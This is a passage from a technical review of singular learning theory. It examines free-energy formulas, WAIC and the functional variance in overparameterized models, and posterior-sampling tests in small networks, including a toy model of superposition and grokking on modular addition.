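### Weakly nonlinear networks

In *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (2024), Hanin and Zlokapa extend the calculation to the activation function

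$$\phi(t) = t + \frac{\psi}{3L}t^3 .$$

The number $\psi$ sets the strength of the nonlinearity. Each layer is nearly linear, but the $L$ small cubic terms add up to an effect of order one. With a fixed activation function such as tanh, the signal would shrink to zero as the depth increased. The approach still requires fewer samples than input dimensions. The derivation, at a self-described physics level of rigour, gives the first two terms of an expansion in $1/N$.

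To lowest order, when the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of samples, the network is equivalent to linear regression on transformed inputs. The transformation places the inputs on a curved surface, a sphere or a hyperbola depending on the sign of $\psi$. The first correction grows with $Ln/N$. For $\psi = 0$ it adds

$$\frac n4\cdot\frac{Ln}N\,(1-Q)^2$$

to the log evidence, which agrees with the exact formula for linear networks at small effective depth. The agreement does not extend far. With $Q = 4$, 10,000 samples, a much larger width and an effective depth of 0.1, the correction is 2,250, but the exact gain is about 1,640.

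For $\psi \neq 0$, a further term depends on how the inputs are distributed. Hanin and Zlokapa study inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall off as $j^{-a}$, with noiseless labels along the $k$-th direction. Greater depth then raises the evidence only if $a$ is less than 2 and $k$ is small compared with $n^{1/a}$, which is about 464 for $a = 1.5$ and 10,000 samples. When $k$ is much larger than $n^{1/a}$, the correction is negative or the expansion breaks down.

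The nonlinear network can also learn more than its scale. Its average prediction changes with $Ln/N$, as if the data reweighted each transformed input by its overlap with the directions in which the training inputs vary most. If all the inputs are nearly perpendicular, this effect disappears and the network behaves like a linear one. So feature learning depends on the structure of the data as well as on the ratio of network size to $n$.

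### Wide networks near interpolation

Hanin and Zlokapa describe the case of more samples than input dimensions as an open problem for their method. Barbier and colleagues use different tools to treat such a case, in which the width is proportional to the input dimension $D$ and the activation function is fully nonlinear. The number of samples $n$ grows like $D^2$, so it is comparable to the number of parameters. The labels come from a "teacher", a network with the same architecture and random weights. The Bayesian "student" is given the architecture and the distribution of the teacher's weights but not their values, so no method could achieve a lower error on average.

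They find that what the student can learn depends on how $n$ scales with $D$. With $n$ of order $D$, a fully connected nonlinear network is equivalent to a linear model, and its hidden weights have no overlap with the teacher's. With $n$ of order $D^2$, hidden units can start to align with individual units of the teacher, a transition they call specialisation. In deeper networks, later layers need more data to specialise than layers nearer the input. Units within a layer also specialise at different sample sizes.

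One of their checks uses $D = 150$ inputs and 75 hidden units, or 11,325 parameters. They sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through parameter space along simulated physical trajectories, and compared the test error with the theory. They also trained random-feature models, whose hidden weights stay at random values. These models had a higher error than the optimally trained network, despite having about three times as many parameters.

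The sampler started close to the teacher's weights, so this test concerns the best achievable error, not whether an algorithm would find it. Barbier and colleagues report that training algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions, as the theory also predicts. They find that this depends on the target, particularly on whether its output weights take discrete values.

Singular learning theory adds little about the target in this example. For a tanh network, a typical teacher uses all 75 units, and its function determines its weights up to swapping units or flipping their signs. The model is then regular near the teacher's weights, with $\lambda = 5{,}662.5$, half the number of parameters. With 11,250 samples, $\lambda/n$ is about 0.5, and it stays there if the network grows and $n$ remains half of $D^2$, so the volume law never applies. Before specialisation, the posterior is also not near the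 teacher's weights, the region that $\lambda$ describes.

### A distribution over neurons

Modular addition is the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Small networks that learn it often show grokking, in which accuracy on new examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob uses this task as an example in which no singularity controls the free energy.

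Vaintrob relies on a mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. According to him, it predicts that, to first order, the input weights of each neuron are independent draws from one fixed distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average over many neurons is accurate even though no single neuron is. Each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the free energy, computed as an integral over that distribution. He says that experiments confirm the predictions. The experiments approximate the Bayesian posterior with Langevin sampling, which adds noise to gradient descent.

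Vaintrob links to the analysis without naming it, but his description fits *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), that work studies a two-layer student network that learns modular addition from a teacher. The network's effective energy has two competing minima, and grokking occurs when the second becomes lower than the first, which is a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. The 2025 paper also reports that simulations showed hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the direction from which the transition is approached. It presents the result as rigorous, but also describes the analysis as a mean-field approximation supported by numerical simulations.

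The Jensen bound on the expected free energy shows why a cost per neuron arises. Consider $N$ neurons whose average is the network's output, and let $\rho$ be a distribution over one neuron's weights under which the average is the correct function. Let $\kappa$ be the relative entropy between $\rho$ and the prior for one neuron, which measures how far $\rho$ departs from the prior. Relative entropy adds up over independent neurons, so drawing every neuron from $\rho$ costs $N\kappa$. The output then still has random errors of order $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose that the output consists of $M$ independent patterns. Reducing the error in each pattern to $1/\sqrt n$ costs roughly $\frac12\log(n/N)$ more, which gives

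$$\mathbb E[F_n] - nS \;\lesssim\; N\kappa + \frac M2\log\frac nN .$$

With 1,000 neurons, 100 patterns and $\kappa = 1$, the second term becomes as large as the first only at about $5\times10^{11}$ samples. In general, the number of samples needed is exponential in the number of neurons. Vaintrob similarly says that the mean-field prediction holds, in a certain idealization, until $n$ is exponential in the number of neurons.

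This rough count also suggests that the mean-field theory and Watanabe's theorem need not contradict each other. As $n$ goes to infinity with the network fixed, $N\kappa$ becomes part of the bounded remainder, and the coefficient of $\log n$ is at most $M/2$. Both theories allow abrupt transitions between two kinds of solution. In Watanabe's theory, the difference in loss is balanced against a difference in $\lambda$ times $\log n$, while in the mean-field theory it is balanced against a difference in $\kappa$ times the number of neurons.

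Vaintrob adds that the mean-field term is not a rational number, whereas $\lambda$ always is. Growth with the number of neurons is a better test than rationality, because the effective coefficient $\lambda(n)$ at a finite $n$ need not be rational in singular learning theory either. A fitted slope that rises in proportion to the width would support a separate contribution to the free energy from each neuron, whereas the $\lambda$ of a one-input tanh network that learns the zero function grows only like the square root of the width.

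### What the proportional theories assume

The proportional theories give a free energy at finite ratios, but they rest on much more specific assumptions than Watanabe's theorem. The linear and weakly nonlinear results assume Gaussian priors and one particular network design, and the zero-noise formulas require fewer samples than input dimensions. These results assume little about the training inputs, however. Li and Sompolinsky assume nothing about the inputs' distribution, and Hanin and Zlokapa need only a mild condition on $\theta_*$. In their two-layer example, Barbier and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and a student that knows the distribution of the teacher's weights, which is unknown for real data.

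To test how much the linear assumption matters, Li and Sompolinsky adapted their formula to ReLU networks with a heuristic argument. Simulations agreed with the adapted formula when the networks were not too deep or too narrow. This suggests that the dependence on $n/N$ is not limited to linear networks, though the proof covers only the linear case.

Combining the two approaches would require applying singularity theory to something other than the individual weights. Vaintrob hopes that, after suitable processing, the free energy of real networks will depend on singularities in a smaller set of relevant variables. In the deep linear network, these variables are the 20,000 entries of $\theta$. The 200 million weights affect the output only through $\theta$, and otherwise affect the free energy only through the prior on its scale. In those variables the model is regular and the width appears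 only in the prior, so the large constant is easy to compute. For nonlinear networks, natural candidates are the quantities that Barbier and colleagues use to describe what the student has learned, such as the overlap between its weights and the teacher's. But these overlaps are defined relative to a known teacher, so real data would require a substitute.

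## Can the gap between training and test loss still be estimated when parameters outnumber data?

The proportional theories need a detailed model of the data, but singular learning theory estimates the test loss from the training samples alone by adding a correction to the training loss. The correction depends on a second constant, the singular fluctuation $\nu$, which does not appear in the leading terms of the free energy formula.

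### Four losses and one gap

Bayes prediction averages forecasts over the posterior, while Gibbs prediction uses the forecast of one parameter drawn at random from it. Each has a test loss and a training loss. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, showed that these four losses obey general relations, and Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, gives their averages over data sets. At $\beta = 1$, the average excess of each loss over the best loss $L(w_0)$ is as follows, up to terms smaller than $1/n$.

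| | test loss | training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $\lambda/n$ | $(\lambda-2\nu)/n$ |
| Gibbs | $(\lambda+\nu)/n$ | $(\lambda-\nu)/n$ |

The gap between test and training loss is $2\nu/n$ in both rows, and averaging the forecasts lowers both losses by $\nu/n$.

In a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$. If the model can represent $q$, $\nu$ also equals $d/2$. Otherwise $\nu = \frac12\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, where $I$ is the average outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself at the best parameter and $J$ is the Hessian of the population loss. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) notes that in singular models $\nu$ generally differs from $\lambda$. The value of $\nu$ also changes with $\beta$, whereas $\lambda$ does not.

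The table does not cover the one network that training produces. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that the parameter with the highest likelihood, or the highest posterior density, has an excess test loss of $C/n$. In singular models $C$ is generally larger than $\lambda$. The Gibbs row applies to a trained network only if training resembles a random draw from the posterior.

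### From the gap to an estimate

The functional variance is

$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Var}_w\bigl[\log p(X_i \mid w)\bigr],$$

where each variance is over parameters drawn from the posterior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, defines $\nu$ at $\beta = 1$ as the limit of $\frac12\mathbb E[V_n]$ as $n$ goes to infinity. Like $\lambda$, it is a limit, so no finite sample determines it. $V_n$ needs only posterior draws at the sample size in hand. In the regression with 10,000 inputs and equally strong signal and noise, $2\nu$ is 10,000, but $V_n$ is about 37 at 100 samples.

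The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) puts $V_n$ where the theory has $2\nu$:

$$\mathrm{WAIC} = T_n + \frac{V_n}n ,$$

where $T_n$ is the Bayes training loss. Its average over data sets matches the expected Bayes test loss up to terms smaller than $1/n$, under the same conditions as the free energy formula.

Leave-one-out cross-validation explains why. To remove sample $X_i$ from the posterior, divide the weight of each parameter by $p(X_i \mid w)$. The loss on $X_i$ of a forecast from the other $n-1$ samples is then exactly $\log\langle e^{-\ell_i}\rangle$, where $\ell_i = \log p(X_i \mid w)$ and the brackets denote the posterior average. The training loss on $X_i$ is $-\log\langle e^{\ell_i}\rangle$. Expanding both gives

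$$\log\langle e^{-\ell_i}\rangle = -\langle\ell_i\rangle + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(\ell_i) - \dots, \qquad -\log\langle e^{\ell_i}\rangle = -\langle\ell_i\rangle - \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(\ell_i) - \dots$$

The training and leave-one-out losses have the same third-order terms, so they differ by $\operatorname{Var}(\ell_i)$ plus fourth-order terms. Adding $V_n/n$ therefore turns the training loss into an approximate leave-one-out loss.

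For every $n$ and $d$, the average of the leave-one-out loss over data sets equals the expected Bayes test loss after $n-1$ samples. Apart from the effect of the one missing sample, any bias in WAIC must come from the neglected fourth-order terms. For a fixed network, the individual variances shrink like $1/n$, and Watanabe proves that the error is of order $1/n^2$. His proof does not guarantee that these variances stay small when $d$ exceeds $n$.

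WAIC is also right only on average. Watanabe shows that for any one data set, the excess Bayes test loss and the excess leave-one-out loss (relative to the loss of $w_0$ on the same samples) add up to $2\lambda/n$, apart from smaller terms. A data set with an unusually low leave-one-out excess therefore has an unusually high test loss.

An older criterion, the deviance information criterion (DIC), uses the loss at the posterior mean of the parameters. In a singular model this mean can lie far from every good parameter, and Watanabe finds that the standard DIC is then off by a constant that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

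Another mistake is to replace the sum of the per-sample variances with the variance of the total log-likelihood. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) equates the two to interpret $\nu$ as a specific heat, but they differ because the log-likelihoods of different samples are correlated under the posterior. In a regular model with many samples, the sum of the variances is $d$ and the variance of the total is $d/2$. More generally, Watanabe's formulas imply that the expected variance of the total tends to $\lambda + \nu'(1)$, where $\nu'$ is the derivative of $\nu$ with respect to $\beta$. Plummer's experiments use the correct sum. For a mixture of two Gaussians with 200 samples, the estimate of $\nu$ fell smoothly as $\beta$ rose from 0.25 to 2.

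### Okuno and Yano's theorem

Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, prove that the functional variance can estimate the gap when the number of parameters $d$ is at least the number of data points $n$. They study linear regression, $y = Xw_0 + {}$noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2/(\alpha n)$ on each weight. The posterior mean is then the ridge regression fit, which minimizes the mean squared error plus $\alpha\|w\|^2$.

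Their target $\Delta$ is the Gibbs test loss minus the Gibbs training loss, summed over the $n$ samples. They measure the test loss on new labels at the same training inputs. This simplifies the algebra, and the gap turns out to be a trace:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{tr}H, \qquad H = X\bigl(X^{\mathsf T}X + n\alpha I\bigr)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T} .$$

$H$ is the regularized hat matrix, which turns the labels into the fitted values. Its diagonal entry $h_i$, the leverage of sample $i$, is how much that sample's prediction changes when its label increases by one unit. Each singular value $s_i$ of $X$ contributes $(s_i^2/n)/(s_i^2/n+\alpha)$ to the trace of $H$. The trace therefore counts the directions that the data determine more strongly than the penalty does, and it does not depend directly on $d$.

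Okuno and Yano also compute the bias exactly. With $b = (I-H)Xw_0$, the part of the true signal that the penalty suppresses,

$$\mathbb E[V_n] - \Delta = -\frac32\sum_i h_i^2 + \sum_i h_i\,(H^2)_{ii} + \frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_i h_ib_i^2 .$$

Every term contains a leverage multiplied by another quantity, so the bias is small if no sample has much influence on its own prediction.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and requires the mean squared length of an input vector and $\sqrt d$ times the largest true weight to stay bounded as $n$ and $d$ grow. Then, with probability tending to 1, the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly. Neither the rate nor its constant depends on $d$. The bound on input length is essential because it limits $\operatorname{tr}H$ to roughly the mean squared length divided by $\alpha$. As $n$ grows, this bounded total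 spreads over more samples, so typical leverages shrink like $1/n$. The slower rate of $1/\sqrt n$ comes from the last of the three bias terms.

The noise does not have to be Gaussian. A more general version also allows other inputs, as long as the left singular vectors of $X$ do not concentrate in a few directions.

### Leverage decides, not the parameter count

The prior in this theorem becomes tighter as data accumulate. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and inputs of mean squared length 1, the prior variance of the signal is 1% of the noise variance at 1,000 samples and 0.01% at 100,000. This is a natural choice when keeping the penalty in the average loss fixed, but a Bayesian would normally choose the prior once. A fixed prior corresponds to an $\alpha$ that falls like $1/n$, and the theorem's bound then grows with $n$ and provides no guarantee.

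The functional variance can still work with a fixed prior. If the true weights come from that prior, the exact bias simplifies to

$$\mathbb E[V_n] = \operatorname{tr}H - \frac12\sum_ih_i^2 .$$

As a regression with 10,000 samples, the regular model with 10,000 parameters and curvatures $1/i^2$ has a trace of about 150, so a typical leverage is 0.015 and the functional variance is too small by only about 1. The error is much larger when the 10,000 inputs are equally important. The next table uses the earlier regression with equally important inputs, in which signal and noise are equally strong. Test loss is measured on fresh inputs, and all losses are excesses over the best loss.

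| $n$ | leverage | Bayes test loss | WAIC's estimate | $\lambda/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.244 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.334 | 0.239 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.0472 | 0.0465 | 0.05 |

WAIC is 29% too low at 100 samples, 19% too low when $n = d$, and accurate to 1.5% at ten samples per parameter. It is far more accurate than $\lambda/n$ in the first rows, but it would still mislead someone choosing between models. A model that ignores the inputs has a loss of 0.347 per sample. At 100 samples the regression improves on this by about 0.001, while the improvement estimated with WAIC is 0.10.

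Reusing the training inputs understates the gap on fresh inputs. At $n = d$, the Gibbs gap in this example is 0.38 per sample on the training inputs and 0.62 on fresh ones, and the functional variance gives 0.31. Okuno and Yano argue that the difference in inputs matters less because the model predicts labels given inputs. That is reasonable when leverages are small, since the two gaps are then nearly equal. But at 100 samples, the gap on fresh inputs is almost exactly twice the gap on the training inputs.

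The worst case is a very wide prior with $d \ge n$. All leverages then approach 1, the gap on the old inputs is 1 per sample, and the functional variance accounts for only half of it. If $d$ exceeds $n$, the gap on fresh inputs grows without limit as the prior widens.

Direct leave-one-out estimates avoid this bias but are harder to compute from posterior draws. In linear regression, the average of $1/p(X_i \mid w)$ over these draws has infinite sampling variance once the leverage of $X_i$ exceeds ½.

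### The Langevin approximation and its tests

Exact posterior sampling in regression requires a $d \times d$ covariance matrix. Okuno and Yano avoid this by running Langevin sampling from the fitted parameters. They then sum the variances of the log-likelihoods along the run to get the Langevin functional variance. With 100 samples and 2,000 parameters, 500 draws took 5.3 seconds, and the exact method took 18.9 seconds.

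Their linear tests used 1.5 parameters per sample, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 50 repetitions. They set the singular values of the input matrix in three ways:

| singular values $s_i$ | $n$ | true gap | Langevin estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt n$ for ten directions, else 0 | 100 | 9.09 | 8.32 |
| | 400 | 9.09 | 8.95 |
| $\sqrt n/i$ | 200 | 4.42 | 3.99 |
| | 800 | 4.46 | 4.34 |
| $\sqrt{n/i}$ | 200 | 29.98 | 22.32 |
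| | 800 | 43.46 | 39.42 |

The last case violates the theorem's condition, because the mean squared length of the inputs grows like $\log n$. The estimate still improves in that case, from 26% to 9% too low. The exact functional variance has a similar bias, so the sampler is not the main cause of the error. A rival estimate, an extension of Takeuchi's information criterion to singular matrices, performs well only in the first case. For $s_i = \sqrt n/i$ and 800 samples, it gives 788 or 278, depending on a cutoff, while the true gap is 4.46.

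For neural networks, Okuno and Yano have no theorem and rely on the idea that a network near its trained parameters is approximately linear in them. They tested tanh networks with one hidden layer of 50 to 150 units and 5 to 15 inputs, which have between 350 and 2,550 parameters. The labels came from a tanh function plus unit noise, and training started near parameters that reproduce the true function. The target was the gap of the trained network itself, again on the training inputs. (Their printed definition divides the gap by $n$, but the reported values make sense only as totals.)

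With 50 samples, the estimate was 31% to 65% of the true gap. In the largest network, the estimate was 7.3 and the gap was 15.9. For networks with more parameters than samples, the estimates were 68% to 108% of the gap with 500 samples and 80% to 106% with 1,000 samples.

The sampler may cause part of the shortfall at 50 samples. The run covers 3,000 steps of size $10^{-5}$, or 0.03 units of simulated time, and a direction with posterior variance $v$ takes about $2v$ units to settle. With 50 samples, a direction along which the loss has curvature 1 needs about 0.04 units, and one with curvature 0.1 needs about 0.4, so the run is too short for either. With 1,000 samples, these times fall to 0.002 and 0.02. The better results at larger $n$ could therefore come from a smaller bias in the functional variance, better sampling, or both.

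Okuno and Yano also used seven real regression data sets with 208 to 949 samples and networks of 700 to 1,800 parameters. They compared the training loss plus the Langevin functional variance with ten-fold cross-validation. The two agreed within 2% on two data sets, and the Langevin estimate was 10% to 34% higher on the other five. They report a rank correlation of 0.75 across the seven data sets.

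The cross-validation losses are a doubtful benchmark, however. Training for each fold started from a network already trained on all the data, including that fold's held-out samples, which lets information about those samples leak into the fit. Three of the cross-validation losses are below the original network's training loss, which is about ½ on every data set on the scale Okuno and Yano use. Okuno and Yano also discarded some folds in which training was unstable. The higher Langevin estimates may therefore be closer to the real test loss than the comparison suggests.

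### Evidence from deeper networks

These tests use small networks with one hidden layer. In large networks, the estimate also depends on whether the sampler explores the posterior at all, as do sampling-based estimates of $\lambda$. Watanabe warned in 2010 that WAIC and cross-validation can disagree if the sampled posterior is inaccurate.

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses WAIC and leave-one-out estimates to predict how Bayesian neural networks perform on data from outside the training distribution. One network approximated the posterior poorly. It used mean-field variational inference, which replaces the posterior with independent distributions for the weights, and was unreliable on every check. Predicting performance on data from a different distribution is also harder than the task WAIC was designed for, because Watanabe's theory assumes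 that test and training samples come from the same distribution.

*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) shows how to approximate WAIC from a posterior at inverse temperature $1/\log n$, which Watanabe's free energy approximation, WBIC, already requires. This could halve the computation needed for the two criteria, but the approximation's error is of order $\sqrt{\log n}/n$. WAIC's correction to the training loss is $V_n/n$, so the method can only be useful if $V_n$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 3.3 at 60,000 samples. The paper describes the convergence of the required sampling in neural networks as an open question.

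Takeuchi's criterion is a way to estimate the gap without posterior sampling. Watanabe proved that in regular models it differs from $\beta V_n$ only by a term of order $1/n$. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) studies it for deep networks close to the tangent kernel regime, where a network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights. Okuno and Yano need the same regime to extend their linear theorem to networks, so success there would not show whether the gap can be estimated for networks whose features change substantially during training.

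The 2026 paper notes that practitioners hold out some of the data when a data set is the size of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. A held-out set measures the test loss of the trained network itself at any ratio of $d$ to $n$, and it requires neither a posterior nor small leverages.

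## Does the formula predict what is found in networks small enough to sample?

The free energy formula describes which parameters the posterior favours. A held-out set does not measure this, so researchers test the formula by sampling from the posterior, which they can do reliably only for networks with few parameters.

### Twenty-one parameters

Murfet and colleagues ran an early test on a network with two inputs, five ReLU units and one output, which has 21 parameters. They generated the data from a network of the same design in which only three, four or five units were active, with weight vectors pointing in evenly spaced directions. Each data set had 1,000 samples, so $n$ was nearly 50 times $d$. They sampled with NUTS, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets the length of its trajectories automatically, and kept 20,000 draws.

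At inverse temperature $\beta$, the theory says that the posterior average of $nL_n(w)$ is about $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$. Murfet and colleagues sampled at five temperatures around $\beta = 0.1$ and estimated $\lambda$ as the slope against $1/\beta$. The points lay close to a straight line, as predicted. The estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 for three, four and five active units, compared with 10.5 for a regular model. Murfet and colleagues regard this rise as confirming their prediction that a more complicated true function would give a larger coefficient. But the rise is only 0.03, and the standard deviations for three and four units are also nearly 0.03.

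A bigger problem is that the estimates are too small. With five active units, the true parameters form a smooth set of dimension 5, one dimension for the rescaling of each unit. A direct check shows that the loss rises quadratically in the 16 remaining directions. A small change to one unit changes the network's function only on that unit's active side, and the five units switch on along different lines, so changes to different units cannot cancel. $\lambda$ is therefore $(21-5)/2 = 8$. Murfet and colleagues instead concluded from the estimate of 0.56 that the loss is not quadratic near this set.

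The likely explanation is the prior, which gave every parameter a standard deviation of 50. Few networks drawn from it come close to the true function. By a rough count, parameters that reproduce the function have about $e^{50}$ times less prior probability than parameters for which all hidden units are inactive and only the output bias is adjusted. At $\beta = 0.1$, fitting the true function improves the tempered likelihood by a factor of only about $e^7$. The sampled posterior would then consist mostly of networks that output a constant. These have one adjustable parameter, which gives a coefficient of ½, close to all three estimates. In that case, the experiment measured an effective coefficient at a loss scale where the network had not yet learned the function.

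In their other experiment, Murfet and colleagues tested the prediction that the excess test loss is $\lambda/n$. They trained all the layers of networks with three inputs and three outputs by gradient descent, then sampled only the last two layers, which have 18 parameters. They averaged over 30 data sets at each sample size and fitted a line through the origin to the excess loss against $1/n$. When the network could represent the true function, the fits for the sampled forecasts explained 92% to 99% of the variance. When it could not, the fit with an intercept explained only 9% to 16% for the deeper networks.

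The slopes themselves do not match the coefficient of the sampled layers. When those layers were linear, they formed a product of two 3 × 3 matrices, for which $\lambda$ is 4.5 if the product has full rank. The measured slopes were 9.7 with one hidden layer before them and 1.3 with five. Training the same shallow network with small batches instead of the full data set raised the slope from 9.7 to 36.7, which means that much of the error came from the unsampled layers. Sampling two layers often gave worse predictions than sampling one, although it should have given better ones. The researchers suspect that the sampler had trouble with the singular geometry of the two layers, even with only 18 parameters.

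### How two solutions trade places

The formula makes a sharper prediction when a network has several competing solutions. If we divide the parameter space into $J$ regions, we can compute a free energy $F$ for each, counting only the prior inside it. Each region's share of the posterior is proportional to $e^{-F}$. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) shows that the free energy of the whole network lies within $\log J$ of the smallest regional one. This holds for every $n$ and $d$ because it is a property of sums of exponentials.

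The asymptotic formula enters when each regional free energy is replaced by

$$nL_k + \lambda_k\log n + c_k ,$$

where $L_k$ is the lowest population loss in region $k$, $\lambda_k$ is its local coefficient and $c_k$ collects the smaller terms. Suppose that solution B has a lower loss than solution A by $\Delta L$, but a higher coefficient by $\Delta\lambda$ and a constant that is higher by $\Delta c$. The posterior is split equally between them when

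$$n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c .$$

The left side grows faster than the right, so the posterior moves from the simpler solution A to the more accurate solution B as $n$ grows, as in the earlier example of a small change to the true function. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies this to the search for a program that explains some data. A program that is wrong but fits well on average can hold most of the posterior at small and moderate $n$ if its coefficient is small. The 2024 review warns that such jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

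### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests this prediction in a model that Anthropic researchers had introduced a year earlier. The network compresses six input features into two numbers and reconstructs them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b)$. Only one feature is active in each input. $W$ has one two-dimensional column per feature, so the network has 12 weights and 6 biases, or 18 parameters.

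Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the 6-gon, the six columns of $W$ point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five columns form a pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth feature. This leaves three parameters free, two weights and a bias, so the 5-gon's coefficient is 3/2 lower than the 6-gon's.

| solution | $\lambda$ | loss | prior term in $c$ |
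|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The last column is half the squared length of the parameter vector. It is included because a standard normal prior gives longer vectors a lower density.

With $\Delta L = 0.02055$, $\Delta\lambda = 1.5$ and equal constants ($\Delta c = 0$), the crossover is at $n = 445$. The 6-gon has longer weights, so $\Delta c = 2.75$, which moves the crossover to 601. If $\Delta c$ were 10, it would be at 990. The switch is gradual. With $\Delta c = 2.75$, the formula gives the 5-gon 86% of the two solutions' combined posterior mass at 500 samples and 14% at 700. For the 5-gon and a square with one positive bias, Chen and colleagues calculate that the prior term moves the crossover from 327 to 380.

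They then sampled the posterior with NUTS. For each $n$ they generated 10 data sets, kept 3,000 draws per data set from six chains, and classified each draw by the number of corners and of positive biases. The posterior switched from 5-gons to 6-gons between 600 and 700 samples, as predicted. This is more than 30 samples per parameter. They advise against reading much into the comparison at 400 samples or fewer, where the classification becomes uncertain and the formula may not apply.

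The agreement is less exact than it looks. The sampled probability model has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the losses in the table do not. Halving the loss gap, as that model requires, moves the predicted crossover from 601 to about 1,320. The constant is also incomplete. It includes the prior density at each polygon, but not how sharply the loss curves around it or how much prior probability the 5-gon's free parameters have. These parameters can vary only within a small region before they interfere with the other five features.

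Including both effects in a Gaussian approximation gives a crossover at roughly 500 samples with the factor of ½, and about half that without it. This estimate could easily be wrong by 150 samples, because only a low barrier separates the two polygons at these sample sizes. So the two omissions probably largely cancel, and the formula succeeds in predicting the right two solutions in the right order, and the sample size of the crossover to within a factor of about two. This is still a strong result for an asymptotic formula whose constant is mostly unknown.

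Gradient descent took a different route. In the training runs, networks moved from the 5-gon to a 5-gon with a positive sixth bias, and the move to the 6-gon was never observed. The formula gives that intermediate solution the same coefficient as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the intermediate solution should never hold most of the posterior.

### Grokking with more parameters than samples

Two recent studies apply these ideas to grokking, the delayed generalization of networks that learn modular addition. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, interprets grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high learning coefficient to a generalizing solution with a low one. In its main experiment, a network learns addition modulo $p = 53$ from 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs, or about 1,124 samples. The network has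 one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. It has 162,816 parameters, so $d$ is about 145 times $n$.

The paper derives formulas for both kinds of solution. For a network of width $H$, a typical generalizing solution has

$$\lambda = \tfrac12H(3p-1),$$

because each unit has $3p$ weights, of which one direction only rescales the unit. Cullen and colleagues estimated the local coefficient with Langevin sampling around the trained parameters, at $n\beta = 30$. The final estimate grew linearly with $p$ and with $H$, as the formula predicts.

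The linear growth with $p$ and $H$ is weak support for the formula, since the total number of parameters, $3pH$, grows the same way. The formula is itself almost a parameter count, and at this size it gives 80,896, which is 0.6% below $d/2$. Cullen and colleagues test only the growth of their estimates, not their absolute values, because the estimates depend on the sampler's settings. A fixed penalty per neuron, as in the mean-field theory of the same task, would also produce linear growth in the width.

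The formula also seems to overestimate the coefficient. It assumes that every change to the units' quadratic functions affects the loss, but the task has only 2,809 inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 values. The parameters can change these values in at most 148,877 independent directions, so the coefficient, calculated as half the number of directions, is at most about 74,400. The training set contains only about 59,600 values, which lowers the limit to 29,800. If the gradients of these values are independent at both the memorizing and the generalizing solution, the training loss has a coefficient of 29,800 at both. Any difference the sampler finds between them must then come from the finite loss scale at which it works.

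The paper's explanation also requires the memorizing solution to have the larger coefficient, but its formulas give the opposite ranking. Treating the input weights as frozen, the paper finds a coefficient of at most $\frac12pH$, or 27,136, for the memorizing solution, which is a third of the value for the generalizing solution. With equal training losses and 1,124 samples, the difference in $\lambda\log n$ is at least 378,000 in favour of memorization. The paper points out that a trained network might effectively use fewer units than it has, which would lower its coefficient. For the generalizing solution's coefficient to fall below 27,136, the network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 units. Since the final estimate grows with the width, the number of units in use would also have to grow in proportion to the width.

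The measured trajectories support the paper's explanation. Averaged over 100 training runs, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak while the network was memorizing and fell as accuracy on new pairs improved, although the estimate used only training data. The sum of the loss curvatures followed the same path until the network had generalized, then rose while the coefficient kept falling. Larger learning rates lowered the peak and shortened the delay before generalization. The coefficient is therefore a useful indicator of grokking in this network, but these results do not test the free energy formula, because $n$ stayed the same and nobody measured how the posterior divides between the two solutions. Cullen and colleagues also treat which solution has the higher posterior probability as a separate question from when training reaches it.

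### Does free energy predict how long grokking takes?

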